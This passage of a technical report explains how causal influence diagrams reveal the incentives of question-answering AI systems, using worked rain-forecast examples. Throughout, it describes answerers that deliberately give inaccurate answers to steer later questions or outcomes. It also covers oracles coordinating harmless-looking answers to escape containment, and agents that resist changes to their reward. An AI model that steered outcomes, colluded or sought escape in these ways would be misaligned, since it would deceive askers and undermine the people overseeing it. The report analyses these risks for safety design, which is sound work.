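# Causal influence diagrams and the incentive to steer future questions

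## Answerers, scores and causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a graph of causes and effects in which some nodes stand for decisions and others for the quantity on which the decision-maker is scored. AI safety researchers use these diagrams to work out what a scoring scheme rewards, often before considering the details of training. If an AI system only answers questions, its developer can score it on each answer alone or on its total over many answers. The choice matters when an early answer can affect what people ask later or how a later question turns out. An inaccurate answer may then raise the total by leading to easier questions later.

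### Question-answering as a safer design

The literature usually calls a system of this kind an oracle. This report calls it an "answerer", and uses "asker" for the person or process that poses the questions and may read the answers. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) described an Oracle AI as one that does not act in the world except by answering questions. They were concerned that machines much more capable than people might direct the future according to flawed goals. Solving that problem in general had proved very hard, so they looked at what restricting the machine's actions could achieve. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

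*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) names two advantages of question-answering systems: they do not directly affect the world, and they do not plan long-term. A trader might ask such a system about stock prices, or a doctor might ask it for a diagnosis. Much ordinary machine learning also fits the description. For example, an image classifier receives a picture as its question and returns a label as its answer.

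Both advantages are conditional. Even if containment is perfect and only answers get out, those answers reach the world through the people who read them, which is the premise of Armstrong and O'Rourke's *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). The absence of long-term planning is a design option. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) write that question-answering systems "can be constructed to lack long-term goals". Whether a particular answerer lacks them depends in large part on how its developers score it.

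### Scoring each answer or scoring the run

Suppose the organiser of a series of open-air concerts wants a probability of rain before each date. One arrangement is to hire a new forecaster for every concert, pay that person according to the accuracy of the one forecast, and never hire them again. Another is to hire a single forecaster for the whole season and pay a bonus on total accuracy. (Paying the same person forecast by forecast would not reproduce the first arrangement, because the fees all end up in one pocket and the forecaster still has a reason to think about later ones.)

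The one-off forecasters work under per-question reward: each answer maximises the expected score of its own question only. The season forecaster works under summed reward, where each answer maximises the expected total over the run, a run being a sequence of questions put to the same answerer. If *S*ₜ is the score on question *t*, the two objectives are

- per-question reward: maximise E[*S*ₜ]
- summed reward: maximise E[*S*ₜ + γ*S*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*S*ₜ₊₂ + …]

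Here E is the expected value, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that sets how much later scores count. When γ = 1, the answerer maximises the undiscounted total of its scores, and when γ = 0, summed reward is the same as per-question reward.

If the concert dates are fixed, the best forecasts are the same under both arrangements. But suppose that a gloomy enough forecast in April would make the organiser move the remaining concerts to August, when it hardly ever rains in that town and forecasting is easy. The season forecaster may now do better by exaggerating the chance of rain in April, giving up some accuracy on one forecast in exchange for a string of easy ones. A one-off forecaster who exaggerated would only lose money. "Steering" will mean choosing a less accurate answer for its effect on later questions or on how questions turn out.

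### The squared-error score

To say how much accuracy the forecaster gives up, we need a score. Let *x* be 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not, and let *r* be the reported probability. The event or fact that settles *x* is the question's resolution. The squared-error score is

score = 1 − (*r* − *x*)²

A report of 0.8 earns 0.96 if it rains and 0.36 if it stays dry. Now let *p* be the probability that the forecaster really assigns to rain, and suppose that the report has no effect on the weather. Then

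E[score] = 1 − *p*(1 − *r*)² − (1 − *p*)*r*²
= 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*r* − *p*)²

Only the last term contains *r*, and it is zero when *r* = *p*. The honest report therefore gets the best expected score, and any other report worsens that score by the square of its distance from *p*.

A score with this property is a proper scoring rule. Armstrong and O'Rourke define a rule for any real-valued quantity *F* and numerical answer *o* as proper if its expectation is highest when *o* equals the expected value of *F*. Every strictly convex, differentiable function *g* yields such a rule, of the form *g*(*o*) + (*F* − *o*)*g*′(*o*). Taking *g*(*o*) = *o*² gives the negative squared error plus *F*², and the extra term doesn't affect the best answer because the oracle in their setting can't influence *F*. If an answer can alter the outcome, as a self-fulfilling forecast does, *p* changes with *r* and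 the two-line proof no longer works.

The term *p*(1 − *p*) is the loss that even an honest forecaster expects. It is 0.25 when the chance of rain is 50 per cent and 0.0475 when the chance is 5 per cent. If those are the chances for April and August, an honest forecaster expects a score of 0.75 on an April question and about 0.95 on an August one. So a proper scoring rule makes honesty optimal within a question, but expected scores still differ between questions. Under per-question reward the difference is harmless, since the question has already arrived when the answerer chooses its answer. Under summed reward, an answerer that can influence which questions come next can benefit from the difference.

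### The elements of a causal influence diagram

Decision analysts developed influence diagrams in the 1980s to help people make better decisions. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) instead use the diagrams to predict the behaviour of a machine learning system trained to optimise a given objective.

A causal influence diagram is based on a causal graph, whose nodes are variables and whose arrows point from causes to effects. A directed path follows the arrows forwards and may not lead back to its starting point. An outside intervention that changes one variable can affect variables downstream of it but not those upstream. For example, if arrows run from "burglar" to "alarm" and from "alarm" to "security company calls", there is a directed path from the burglar to the call. Setting off the alarm by hand may cause the call, but it does not affect whether there is a burglar.

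A causal influence diagram adds a decision-maker to this picture by sorting the nodes into three kinds. Decision nodes are the variables that the decision-maker sets, utility nodes are the variables whose sum it maximises, and the rest are chance nodes (some papers call them structure nodes). One forecast for one concert needs only a node of each kind:

```
Clouds - - - > Report -----> Score
   |                           ^
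   |                           |
   +---------------------------+
```

"Clouds" is a chance node for the state of the sky that morning, "Report" is the forecaster's decision, and "Score" is the utility node. The solid arrow from "Report" to "Score" is there because the score depends on the number reported. The solid arrow from "Clouds" to "Score" is there because clouds bring rain, and the score also depends on whether it rains. (Rain could have had its own node, since how finely to divide up the world is partly the modeller's choice.) The dotted arrow into "Report" is an information link. Arrows into a decision node show what the decision-maker can observe when it decides. The lack of an arrow from "Report" to "Clouds" also matters, because it encodes the assumption that forecasts do not change the weather.

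A policy is a rule for what the decision-maker will do given each thing it might observe, possibly with some randomness. Suppose that half of all mornings are cloudy, and that it rains after 70 per cent of cloudy mornings and 10 per cent of clear ones. The policy "report 0.7 if cloudy and 0.1 if clear" has an expected score of 0.85. The policy "always report 0.4", which gives the overall frequency of rain, has an expected score of 0.76. The first policy is optimal, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected score.

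The percentages are not part of the diagram. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues distinguish the graph, which records only which variables affect which, from a model, which also specifies the probabilities. Much can be inferred from the graph alone. In this one, the forecaster cannot improve the score by changing the clouds, whatever the percentages, because no directed path leads from the report to the clouds. Calculating the size of an effect requires the probabilities too.

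### The case for episodic reward

Armstrong and O'Rourke require, as a safety condition, that an answerer's reward not extend beyond the current question. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic: the oracle may be arbitrarily intelligent, at least one possible output would lead to its release from containment, and release would bring it the highest possible reward. To address this risk, one of their two designs, the low-bandwidth oracle, allows only answers from a list that the designers believe to be safe, for example because every answer on it is very short.

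Such a list protects against a single bad answer, but not against a series of answers that are each harmless and together amount to a dangerous message. They therefore call it crucial that the reward be episodic, meaning that the system maximises the reward for its next output, regardless of the state of the world after many questions. (In reinforcement learning, an episode is a period of activity, and reward stops being counted when it ends.) When each episode contains one question, this is per-question reward.

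The paper illustrates the danger with two oracles sharing a task, which it regards as similar to rewarding one oracle over several questions. Suppose the designers trust messages of up to 5 bits, but the question has 1,024 possible answers, which require 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. This is safe if they can check the first half, reward the first oracle and shut it down before starting the second. If they can only check the two halves together, each oracle can contribute half of a message that gets both of them released. The paper therefore claims safety only as long as the tasks remain episodic and users take certain precautions with multiple oracles.

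This argument is about escape, and it relies on a strong assumption about what escape is worth to the oracle. A later version of the worry depends on neither. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals in the world. In discussing how goal-directed behaviour might re-emerge, the paper warns that an AI which maximised its predictive accuracy over the long run could do well by making the world easier to predict. The objective in this case is accuracy itself, which is what the asker wanted.

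The warning is brief and hedged, and the paper offers no model of when the strategy would be worthwhile, but it seems right in principle. The concert forecaster who gets the season moved to August is a small example, although that forecaster changes which questions come up, while an answerer that made people's behaviour more regular would change how the questions resolve. Either approach can raise total accuracy without helping the asker.

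One precaution in the same paper is that the system should carry no memory from one query to the next. This makes elaborate plans harder to sustain but would not be enough on its own. The April forecast moves the concerts whether or not the forecaster remembers making it. If the organiser tried several forecasters without memory and kept the one with the best season total, that could still be the gloomy one.

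More recent work on the same project explicitly addresses this kind of selection. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, say that choosing among saved versions of a model, or among its outputs, based on errors measured after deployment would create pressure to steer the world. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, require a "myopic" training signal, based only on the accuracy of the prediction for the given query, and exclude objectives that optimise for anticipated future performance. This is close to the episodic requirement of 2017, but applied to the training process.

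### What it means for a scheme to create an incentive

In this report, an answerer can have an incentive without wanting anything. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) applies the term to both humans and machines. For example, a chess player or a chess program often has an incentive to capture the opponent's queen, and a pilot or an autopilot has an incentive to move to a safe altitude. We can use such incentives to predict behaviour, though imperfectly, without knowing how the player or the program works inside. We only need to assume that it is capable enough to do what helps it reach its goal.

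What helps achieve a goal depends on the environment, so Carey and colleagues describe incentives relative to an environment with a definite causal structure. The season forecaster's bonus creates a reason to exaggerate in April if the organiser moves concerts in response to forecasts, but not if the dates are fixed. Everitt, Carey and colleagues give formal definitions that make it possible to test whether a scoring scheme and an environment together create an incentive.

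The answerer doesn't have to receive any reward while it is in use. Developers often train a system, freeze it and then deploy it with no further scoring. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues therefore call the agent's utility "a kind of fiction". The fiction is useful for predicting what the frozen system does, because the system still acts as if it were maximising its training reward. These predictions are less accurate for a system of limited ability, which may never discover that a gloomy April forecast increases its reward.

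## The tests for control incentives and response incentives

A scoring scheme can reward an answerer for influencing a variable or for reacting to one. Everitt, Carey and colleagues define an incentive of each sort: the instrumental control incentive ("control incentive" for short) and the response incentive. For each they prove a criterion that anyone can check on the diagram without knowing any probabilities. The rain forecast for a single concert is enough to show how both work, once its diagram has a few more nodes:

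```
Pressure -----> Clouds ------> Rain
                  :             |
                  :             |
                  v             v
Weekday - - - > Report ------> Score
   |              |
   |              v
   +----------> Turnout
```

The dotted information links show that the forecaster sees the clouds and knows the day of the week. "Pressure" is the overnight air pressure, which affects the rain only through the clouds. "Turnout" is the audience size. It depends on the weekday and on the forecast, which the organiser publishes, but the score depends only on the report and the rain.

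### Structural causal influence models

Both definitions compare what happened with what would have happened on the same morning if one thing had been different. Probabilities alone can't settle that. It rains after 70 per cent of cloudy mornings, but this doesn't tell us whether one particular wet day would have been dry under a clear sky. A structural causal influence model does tell us, because it moves all the randomness into separate background variables. It consists of

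- a causal influence diagram whose nodes each have finitely many possible values, with real numbers as the values of the utility nodes
- a background variable for each node, standing for every influence that the diagram leaves out
- a function for each node except the decision, which computes the node's value from its parents in the diagram and its background variable
- a probability distribution over the background variables, which are independent of one another.

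Let the background variable for rain be a whole number from 1 to 10, each equally likely. After a cloudy morning it rains if the number is 7 or less, and after a clear one only if the number is 1. These rules give the 70 and 10 per cent chances of rain used earlier. With them we can also say that if the morning is cloudy and the number is 4, it rains, but the same day would have stayed dry had the morning been clear.

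The decision has no function until someone supplies a policy, after which the background variables determine the values of all the other variables. To intervene on a variable, we replace its function with a constant and recompute the variables downstream of it. U is the total score, and X_d is the value that a variable X would take if the decision were *d*.

The control test also needs the nested counterfactual U_{X_d}. To calculate it, we first set the decision to *d* and note the value that X takes. Then we let the decision follow the actual policy again, force X to keep the value we noted, and compute the total score. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, describe this as giving the agent two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through X and another that affects it in every other way.

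For an example with numbers, change the question. The forecaster must now say how likely the concert is to sell out, and may report only 0.4 or 0.9. People like to go where they expect a crowd, so a published 0.9 produces a 90 per cent chance of selling out and a published 0.4 produces a 40 per cent chance. Both reports are accurate once published. Under the squared-error score, 0.9 earns 0.91 on average and 0.4 earns 0.76, so the optimal policy is to report 0.9. Now let *d* be the report of 0.4 and X the turnout. The concert sells out 40 per cent of the time, as it would after a report of 0.4, but the scorer still marks the actual report of 0.9:

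E[U_{X_d}] = 1 − 0.4 × (0.1)² − 0.6 × (0.9)² = 0.51

This is lower than the 0.76 the forecaster would get by actually reporting 0.4, because only the turnout has changed and the report no longer matches it.

### The control test

An answerer has a control incentive on X, given what it observes, if under every optimal policy

E[U_{X_d} | observations] ≠ E[U | observations]

for some alternative decision *d*. In the sell-out example the two sides are 0.51 and 0.91, so there is a control incentive on turnout. Statisticians who study mediation would call the difference a natural indirect effect of the decision on the score through X.

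Under the graphical criterion, a diagram admits a control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through X. "Admits" means that at least one model compatible with the diagram has the incentive. The path may end at X, so the score meets the criterion if the answer affects it. No other variable in the diagram for the rain question meets it, because the turnout has no arrow to the score and the report does not affect the rain.

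A missing path rules the incentive out. If no directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node, then no directed path leads from the decision to X, or none leads from X to a utility node. In the first case, changing the decision leaves X as it was, so forcing X to take its value under the new decision changes nothing. In the second, forcing X to take any value leaves the score unchanged. In both cases, U_{X_d} equals U for every setting of the background variables, so their expected values are equal too. This holds for any probabilities and any policy, optimal or not.

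To prove the other direction, Everitt, Carey and colleagues take any diagram with such a path and build a model in which the incentive exists. Every node on the path is 0 or 1 and copies the node before it, and every other node is 0. The score then equals the decision, so the only optimal policy is to choose 1. If X instead takes the value it would have had under a decision of 0, the remaining nodes on the path copy that 0 and the score falls from 1 to 0. Real environments rarely work this way, but the example proves that the arrows alone can't rule out the incentive.

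Carey and colleagues had defined the concept slightly more loosely a year earlier, under the name "control incentive". Their definition required that for every optimal policy there be some set of observations, with positive probability, and some alternative decision for which the two expectations differ. Different optimal policies could therefore meet the condition in different situations. The 2021 definition fixes the observations first and requires the expectations to differ for all optimal policies in that one situation. (Its formula does not specify which *d* it means, but "some *d*" is the only workable reading, since repeating the actual decision never changes anything.) Both versions have the same graphical criterion.

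Neither definition requires the answerer to choose its answer *because of* the effect on X. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) compares the control test with an earlier definition of intent, also stated in terms of causal models. Roughly, an agent intends to influence X if some other policy would do at least as well as its chosen one if X were guaranteed to turn out as it does under the chosen one. The sell-out forecaster does not meet this definition. If the concert had a 90 per cent chance of selling out regardless of the report, a report of 0.4 would earn only 0.66, so the forecaster would still report 0.9. Intent has the same graphical criterion as a control incentive, but this case shows that a model can have a control incentive without intent.

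### The response test

A policy responds to X if intervening on X would change the decision for some setting of the background variables. X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. The policy stays fixed during the intervention, so the answerer can't learn of the tampering and adopt a new rule.

The best rule for the rain question is to report 0.7 if it is cloudy and 0.1 if it is clear. Clearing the sky on a cloudy morning would change the report from 0.7 to 0.1, so there is a response incentive on clouds. There is also a response incentive on air pressure if higher pressure would have cleared the sky, even though the forecaster never looks at a barometer.

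The word "every" in the definition deals with ties. If two answers have the same expected score, an optimal policy might choose between them based on the day of the week, but the scoring scheme does not require it to.

For a response incentive, X must be able to affect the decision, and it must do so through an observation that is worth using. The way to identify such observations is d-separation, a standard method for reading statistical independence off a causal graph. Take two nodes and a set of other nodes whose values are known. Trace every path between the two, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and check whether the known nodes block it:

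- In a chain A → B → C or a fork A ← B → C, knowing B blocks the path. Once we know whether it is cloudy, the air pressure contains no further information about rain.
- In a collider A → B ← C, the path is blocked *unless* we know B or something downstream of it. Weekday and forecast both affect turnout, so a small crowd on a Saturday suggests that the forecast was gloomy.

If every path is blocked, the known nodes d-separate the two, which are then independent given the known nodes in every compatible model.

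An observation is nonrequisite if the decision and the other observations together d-separate it from all the utility nodes downstream of the decision. Otherwise it is requisite. The decision counts as known because a requisite observation must help predict the score of a given answer, and affecting the answer isn't enough.

To test whether the clouds are requisite, we treat the report and the weekday as known. The path Clouds → Rain → Score contains neither, so it is open and the clouds are requisite.

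To test the weekday, we treat the report and the clouds as known. There are four paths from the weekday to the score:

- Weekday → Report → Score is blocked at the report, which is known.
- Weekday → Turnout ← Report → Score is blocked at the turnout, an unknown collider.
- Weekday → Turnout ← Report ← Clouds → Rain → Score is blocked there too.
- Weekday → Report ← Clouds → Rain → Score is open at the report, because the report is a collider on this path and is known. But it is blocked at the clouds.

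The weekday is therefore nonrequisite. Deleting the information links from all nonrequisite observations gives the diagram's minimal reduction. Here, this removes only the dotted arrow from weekday to report.

A diagram admits a response incentive on X if and only if its minimal reduction has a directed path from X to the decision. Pressure and clouds meet this criterion. The weekday has such a path only in the original diagram, and rain has none in either diagram because it comes after the report. The 2020 paper has an equivalent criterion with three conditions: a directed path from X to an observation, a directed path from the decision to a utility node, and an open path between that observation and that utility node.

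Everitt, Carey and colleagues prove that a missing path rules out a response incentive by first showing that some optimal policy uses only requisite observations. Any optimal policy can be changed to treat every nonrequisite observation as though it had some fixed, possible value. The policy stays optimal because, given the decision and the requisite observations, the nonrequisite ones are independent of the score. If the minimal reduction has no path from X to the decision, X can't affect what this policy does. Since at least one optimal policy doesn't respond to X, there is no response incentive.

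The converse again requires a construction, because under d-separation an open path implies only that an observation and the score can be statistically dependent, not that an answerer would do worse without the observation. In the simplest version of the model, a fair coin *S* takes the value +1 or −1, the score is *S* times the decision, and the answerer receives a signal equal to X times *S*. Normally X is 1, so an optimal policy copies the signal and scores 1. Setting X to 0 would erase the signal, and decisions made without it score 0 on average, so the intervention must change at least some of an optimal policy's decisions. Where the open path contains colliders, the full proof uses several coins, and the answerer learns from each collider whether two neighbouring coins match.

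Whether a response incentive is desirable depends on the variable. An asker wants forecasts that respond to the clouds, and the operator of an AI system wants the system to respond to a shutdown button. In another example from the 2021 paper, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and their high school. Race affects which school they attended, and the school affects how well they were taught, while gender has no effect on grades in this hypothetical group. The diagram admits a response incentive on race, even though race is not an input to the predictor. It admits none on gender, which is an input. Removing the high school from the inputs removes the incentive on race.

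### Value of information and value of control

Value of information, an older concept from decision analysis, is easy to confuse with control and response incentives. The value of information of X is the gain in the best achievable expected score from observing X before deciding. Seeing the clouds raises the rain forecaster's best score from 0.76 to 0.85, a gain of 0.09. Knowing in advance whether it will rain would raise it to 1, a further gain of 0.15. The test for whether a diagram allows X to have value of information is to add an information link from X to the decision, if there isn't one already, and check whether X is requisite. The test works only for variables that aren't downstream of the decision, because a link from a downstream variable would create a loop.

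The value of control of X is the gain from letting the decision-maker also choose how X is determined. A forecaster who could ensure that every morning was clear would score 0.91, a gain of 0.06, and one who could prevent rain would score 1. A diagram admits positive value of control if the minimal reduction has a directed path from X to a utility node. The path may pass through the decision, because a decision-maker can also benefit from making an observation more informative. In an example from Everitt, Fox and colleagues, a man deciding whether to water his lawn might value control of the weather forecast so that he could make it more accurate.

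The following table applies all four criteria to the rain question, along with the criterion for impact incentives explained below.

| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Control incentive | Impact incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | no | possible | possible | no | no |
| Clouds | possible | possible | possible | no | no |
| Rain | possible | no | possible | no | no |
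| Weekday | no | no | no | no | no |
| Turnout | not defined | no | no | no | possible |

Pressure and rain show why value of information and response incentives need separate names. Pressure influences the report, but the forecaster would learn nothing new from it. Rain would be very useful to know, but it can't influence a report made before it falls.

A 2019 version of the theory called positive value of control an "intervention incentive" and positive value of information an "observation incentive". Carey and colleagues objected that these definitions include variables the agent can't influence or observe. A chess program would have an intervention incentive on its opponent resigning at once, although it can't make anyone resign. A pilot would have an observation incentive on altitude even if the altitude sensors were broken beyond repair. Under the 2019 definition, the rain forecaster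 has an intervention incentive on the weather because dry weather would improve its score, but this doesn't help predict what the forecaster will report. The control test also requires that the decision can affect the variable.

### Possible incentives and actual ones

A missing path proves there is no incentive, but a path proves only that some choice of numbers would produce an incentive. Suppose the sell-out forecaster's report influences who comes to the concert, but the chance of selling out is 60 per cent whichever report the organiser publishes. The diagram still has a path from report to turnout to score, but the two sides of the control test are equal, so there is no control incentive.

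Carey notes that nobody has established how often an incentive is present when the diagram allows it. A comparable result is known for d-separation, where nodes joined by an open path are dependent in almost all compatible models. A similar theorem for incentives would make a path strong evidence of some incentive, though possibly a tiny one.

The conclusion from a missing path is only as reliable as the diagram. Both the 2021 paper and Carey's thesis illustrate this with a decision D of 0 or 1, a variable W that copies it, and a score of W + D. Someone who left out the arrow from W to the score and wrote the score as 2D would predict the same data under every policy, but would miss the control incentive on W. Observing the system in ordinary operation would never reveal the error, so the modeller needs to know how the score is computed or intervene on W directly. Developers often know how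 the score is computed because they design it.

### Side effects and impact incentives

The control test excludes side effects by design. On cloudy mornings every optimal rain forecaster reports 0.7, and the published forecast keeps people at home, so turnout is reliably low. There is still no control incentive on turnout, because turnout does not affect the score. Someone worried about the audience might reasonably object that the test misses this harm. Carey raises the same problem for a system that recommends videos. If the videos that users already prefer to click on are also persuasive, the system can change users' opinions without gaining anything from the change.

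The 2020 paper is now titled *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, and a chapter of that name in Carey's thesis adds a definition for such cases. It requires a baseline policy, a measure of distance and a threshold. There is an impact incentive on X if, under every optimal policy, X differs from its value under the baseline by more than the threshold for some setting of the background variables. Suppose that 1,000 people come when the forecast chance of rain is zero, and 100 fewer come for every ten percentage points the forecast rises. If the baseline policy is "always report 0.4", the crowd is always 600. The optimal policy gives 300 on cloudy days and 900 on clear ones, so the crowd on any given day differs from the baseline by 300, although the average is 600 under both policies.

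A diagram admits an impact incentive on X if and only if X and at least one utility node are both downstream of the decision. If X is not downstream of the decision, no policy can change it. If no utility node is downstream, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, which has no impact relative to itself. For the converse, let X and the utility both copy a decision of 0 or 1. The optimal policy chooses 1, so X differs from its value under a baseline that always chooses 0.

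The impact criterion covers side effects as well as everything the control criterion covers, but it is much less selective. An answerer's report always affects the answerer's score, so every variable that the report can influence admits an impact incentive. The control criterion includes only the variables through which the report could raise that score.

Carey and colleagues warn that a forecast can affect a variable even when there is no control incentive on it, because variables can move together. Suppose the question is how many cars will be in the car park. No path leads from the number of train passengers to the score, so there is no control incentive on that number, but a forecast that attracts more drivers may attract more train passengers too.

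A more serious difficulty is that how the modeller draws the diagram can determine whether an effect counts as a means or a side effect. Carey gives an example credited to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. A Q-learner is a program that estimates the expected reward of each available action and takes the action with the highest estimate. If the utility node is the reward itself, a path runs from the action through the next state of the world to the reward, so the diagram admits a control incentive on the next state. But the modeller could instead treat only the component that picks the highest estimate as the decision-maker, and make that estimate the utility node. The estimate depends only on the current state and the action, so the next state becomes a side effect and the control incentive disappears. The program and its behaviour are the same in both cases, and its influence on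 the next state may be just as finely tuned to the reward.

The same could happen with a season forecaster that had learned to estimate its season total for each possible April report and always gave the report with the highest estimate. A diagram with that estimate as its utility node would admit no control incentive on the concert dates, even though the concerts would still move to August. The control test would flag the dates only if the utility node were the season total that the estimates predict. The impact criterion would flag them under either diagram.

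## Drawing the diagram for a run of questions

The diagrams so far have had one decision, but a season forecaster makes one for every concert. A small example is a season of two concerts, the first in April. Before the first concert, the organiser reads its forecast and decides whether to hold the second in April too or move it to August. The second question is whether it will rain on the date the organiser chooses.

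### The nodes

For question number *i*, the standard diagram has six nodes:

- Bᵢ, the asker's beliefs and traits when choosing the question
- Qᵢ, the question
- Aᵢ, the answer, which is the decision node
- Wᵢ, the state of the world after the answer comes out, so far as it bears on any question in the run
- Yᵢ, the resolution, such as rain or no rain
- Rᵢ, the score on that question (earlier written *S*ₜ).

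```
          +------------------------------+
          |                              v
B₁ -----> Q₁ - - - > A₁ -----> W₁ -----> Y₁ -----> R₁
                     |                             ^
                     +-----------------------------+
```

The score compares the answer with the resolution, so R₁ has an arrow from each. Q₁ has an arrow to Y₁ because the question determines which event counts. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues use only four nodes for a question-answering system: question, answer, state and reward. Separating the resolution from the state lets the diagram show when a question settles, and the asker's node shows how one answer can lead to the next question. Anything else the answerer observes, such as the clouds that morning, needs a node with a dotted arrow into Aᵢ.

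Every question needs its own copy of each node because the arrows cannot form a loop. The organiser's beliefs affect the question and the answer affects the organiser's beliefs, so a single belief node would cause itself. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) also models repeated decisions with a recurring block. In one example, a person decides how much to spend in each of two periods, and the savings from the first are a "bridge" to the second. A run of questions usually has two bridges, the organiser's beliefs and the state of the world.

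### Deciding which arrows belong

According to Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, a directed path should run from X to Y if and only if changing X from outside could affect Y. The table applies this general rule to the arrows most often in doubt.

| Arrow | Include it if | Two-concert season |
|---|---|---|
| A₁ → B₂ | the asker learns A₁ before choosing Q₂ | yes |
| B₂ → Q₂ | the asker is still free to choose Q₂ by then | yes |
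| A₁ → W₁ | readers act on A₁ in a way that could affect a resolution | no, they can't change the weather |
| W₁ → Y₁ | Y₁ is still open when A₁ comes out | yes |
| W₁ → B₂ | the asker sees what happens after A₁ before choosing Q₂ | no, the organiser decides before the concert |
| W₁ → W₂ | earlier events can affect later ones | yes |
| B₂ → W₂ | the asker acts on those beliefs in a way that could affect a resolution | no |
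| W₂ → Y₁ | Y₁ is still open after A₂ comes out | no |
| Q₁, A₁ → A₂ (dotted) | the answerer keeps a record of earlier questions | yes |

Whether an earlier answer can influence Q₂ depends on when the asker chooses Q₂, not when the answerer receives it. If the organiser wrote both questions in March, the April forecast can't have influenced the second one. Hiding the answers from the asker doesn't always prevent this influence, because the asker may notice what other readers do. For example, an organiser who never sees the forecast may still see that ticket sales have collapsed.

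The wording of a question doesn't affect whether people act on the answer, so an asker can't avoid the problem by asking what would happen if nobody read the answer. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) objects that the asker does read it, so when the outcome depends on what the asker believes, the answer describes a world different from the real one. In the diagram, the new wording changes what Y₁ is but doesn't remove the arrow from A₁ to W₁.

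A question about last year's rainfall is settled before the answer comes out, so nothing the answer causes can change the fact. If the scorer relies on somebody's record of the rainfall, that record needs its own node, because people can still alter it. By contrast, a question asked in April about total attendance over the season stays open until the last concert, so the second forecast can affect the score of the first.

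### Reducing many answers to one decision

The tests for control and response incentives apply to diagrams with a single decision. To use them on a run of questions, the modeller picks one answer, say A₁, as the decision and specifies a policy for each of the others. As Carey and colleagues point out, a decision with a specified policy is an ordinary variable. A₂ therefore becomes a chance node, and the dotted arrows into it become solid. A directed path from A₁ can now pass through the later answer, as in A₁ → B₂ → Q₂ → A₂ → R₂. The modeller then repeats the analysis with A₂ as the decision.

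We can choose the policies for the later answers by working backwards. Nilsson and Lauritzen (2013), in *Evaluating Influence Diagrams using LIMIDs*, find the best policy for the last decision, turn that decision into a chance node that follows the policy, and move to the decision before it. In the two-concert season, nothing comes after the second forecast, so the best policy there is to report the true probability. With that policy fixed, the expected second score is 0.75 in April and about 0.95 in August, and these are the values that matter for choosing the first forecast.

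Nilsson and Lauritzen prove that this procedure finds the best overall plan when the decision-maker remembers everything it knew and did at earlier decisions. Their diagrams can also represent forgetting. In one example, a pig breeder keeps no records, so each month's decision about treating a pig depends only on that month's disease test. An answerer with no memory between questions is in much the same position, and optimising its decisions one at a time can miss the best plan. Suppose the organiser of a longer season moves the remaining concerts only after two gloomy forecasts in a row. Exaggerating only one forecast gains nothing, but exaggerating both might raise the total. To find such cases we have to treat the whole policy as the decision, which is also the better model of some kinds of training.

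The fixed policy should be the one the later answers will actually follow, which may differ from the one that would best suit the current answer. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) show that an agent's incentives can depend on which policy it assumes for its later actions. They consider agents whose reward function may change between actions. An agent that expects its later actions to follow the new reward function may have a reason to prevent the change, but under certain assumptions, an agent that plans as if it will keep pursuing its current reward function does not.

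Something similar can happen if, between questions, developers retrain an answerer on data that its earlier answers have affected. The policy for A₂ then needs its own node, with an arrow from W₁. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues exclude this arrow by keeping the consequences of their predictor's answers out of the data for the current training run.

### Writing the scoring scheme as weights

Let *w*ᵢⱼ be the weight that the scoring scheme gives to the score on question *j* when the answerer chooses answer *i*. The objective of Aᵢ is then to maximise

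E[Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼRⱼ]

Per-question reward sets *w*ᵢᵢ = 1 and every other weight to 0. A plain sum gives a weight of 1 to the current question and every later one, and discounting gives them γ^(*j*−*i*). For a run of three questions and γ = 0.9, the weights on R₁, R₂ and R₃ are:

| Decision | Per-question reward | Plain sum | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0.9, 0.81 |
| A₂ | 0, 1, 0 | –, 1, 1 | –, 1, 0.9 |
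| A₃ | 0, 0, 1 | –, –, 1 | –, –, 1 |

The dashes stand for scores on questions that have already settled, where the weight makes no difference. If an earlier question is still open, the modeller has to replace the dash with a number, which is 1 for a bonus on the season total.

When A₁ is the decision, the scores with non-zero weights in its row are utility nodes and the others are chance nodes. Switching from summed to per-question reward therefore changes which scores are utility nodes, but not the arrows among the questions, the asker and the world. The diagram shows only whether a weight is zero, so weights of 0.01 and 1 look the same.

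*MONA* (2025) is a precedent. It proposes a training method that does not reward an agent for the results of its future actions. The foresight comes instead from an overseer's approval of each action. The paper compares the method's causal influence diagram with that of ordinary reinforcement learning, and the main difference is that MONA's diagram leaves out future rewards. In the notation used here, MONA has the per-question weights, and the approval counts as part of Rᵢ.

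A score can have effects of its own. An organiser who sees a poor first score may trust the next forecast less, so the diagram needs an arrow from R₁ to B₂. The 2021 definition of a causal influence diagram doesn't allow arrows out of utility nodes, so R₁ stays a chance node and a separate utility node has the value *w*₁₁R₁.

### Three ways of choosing the questions

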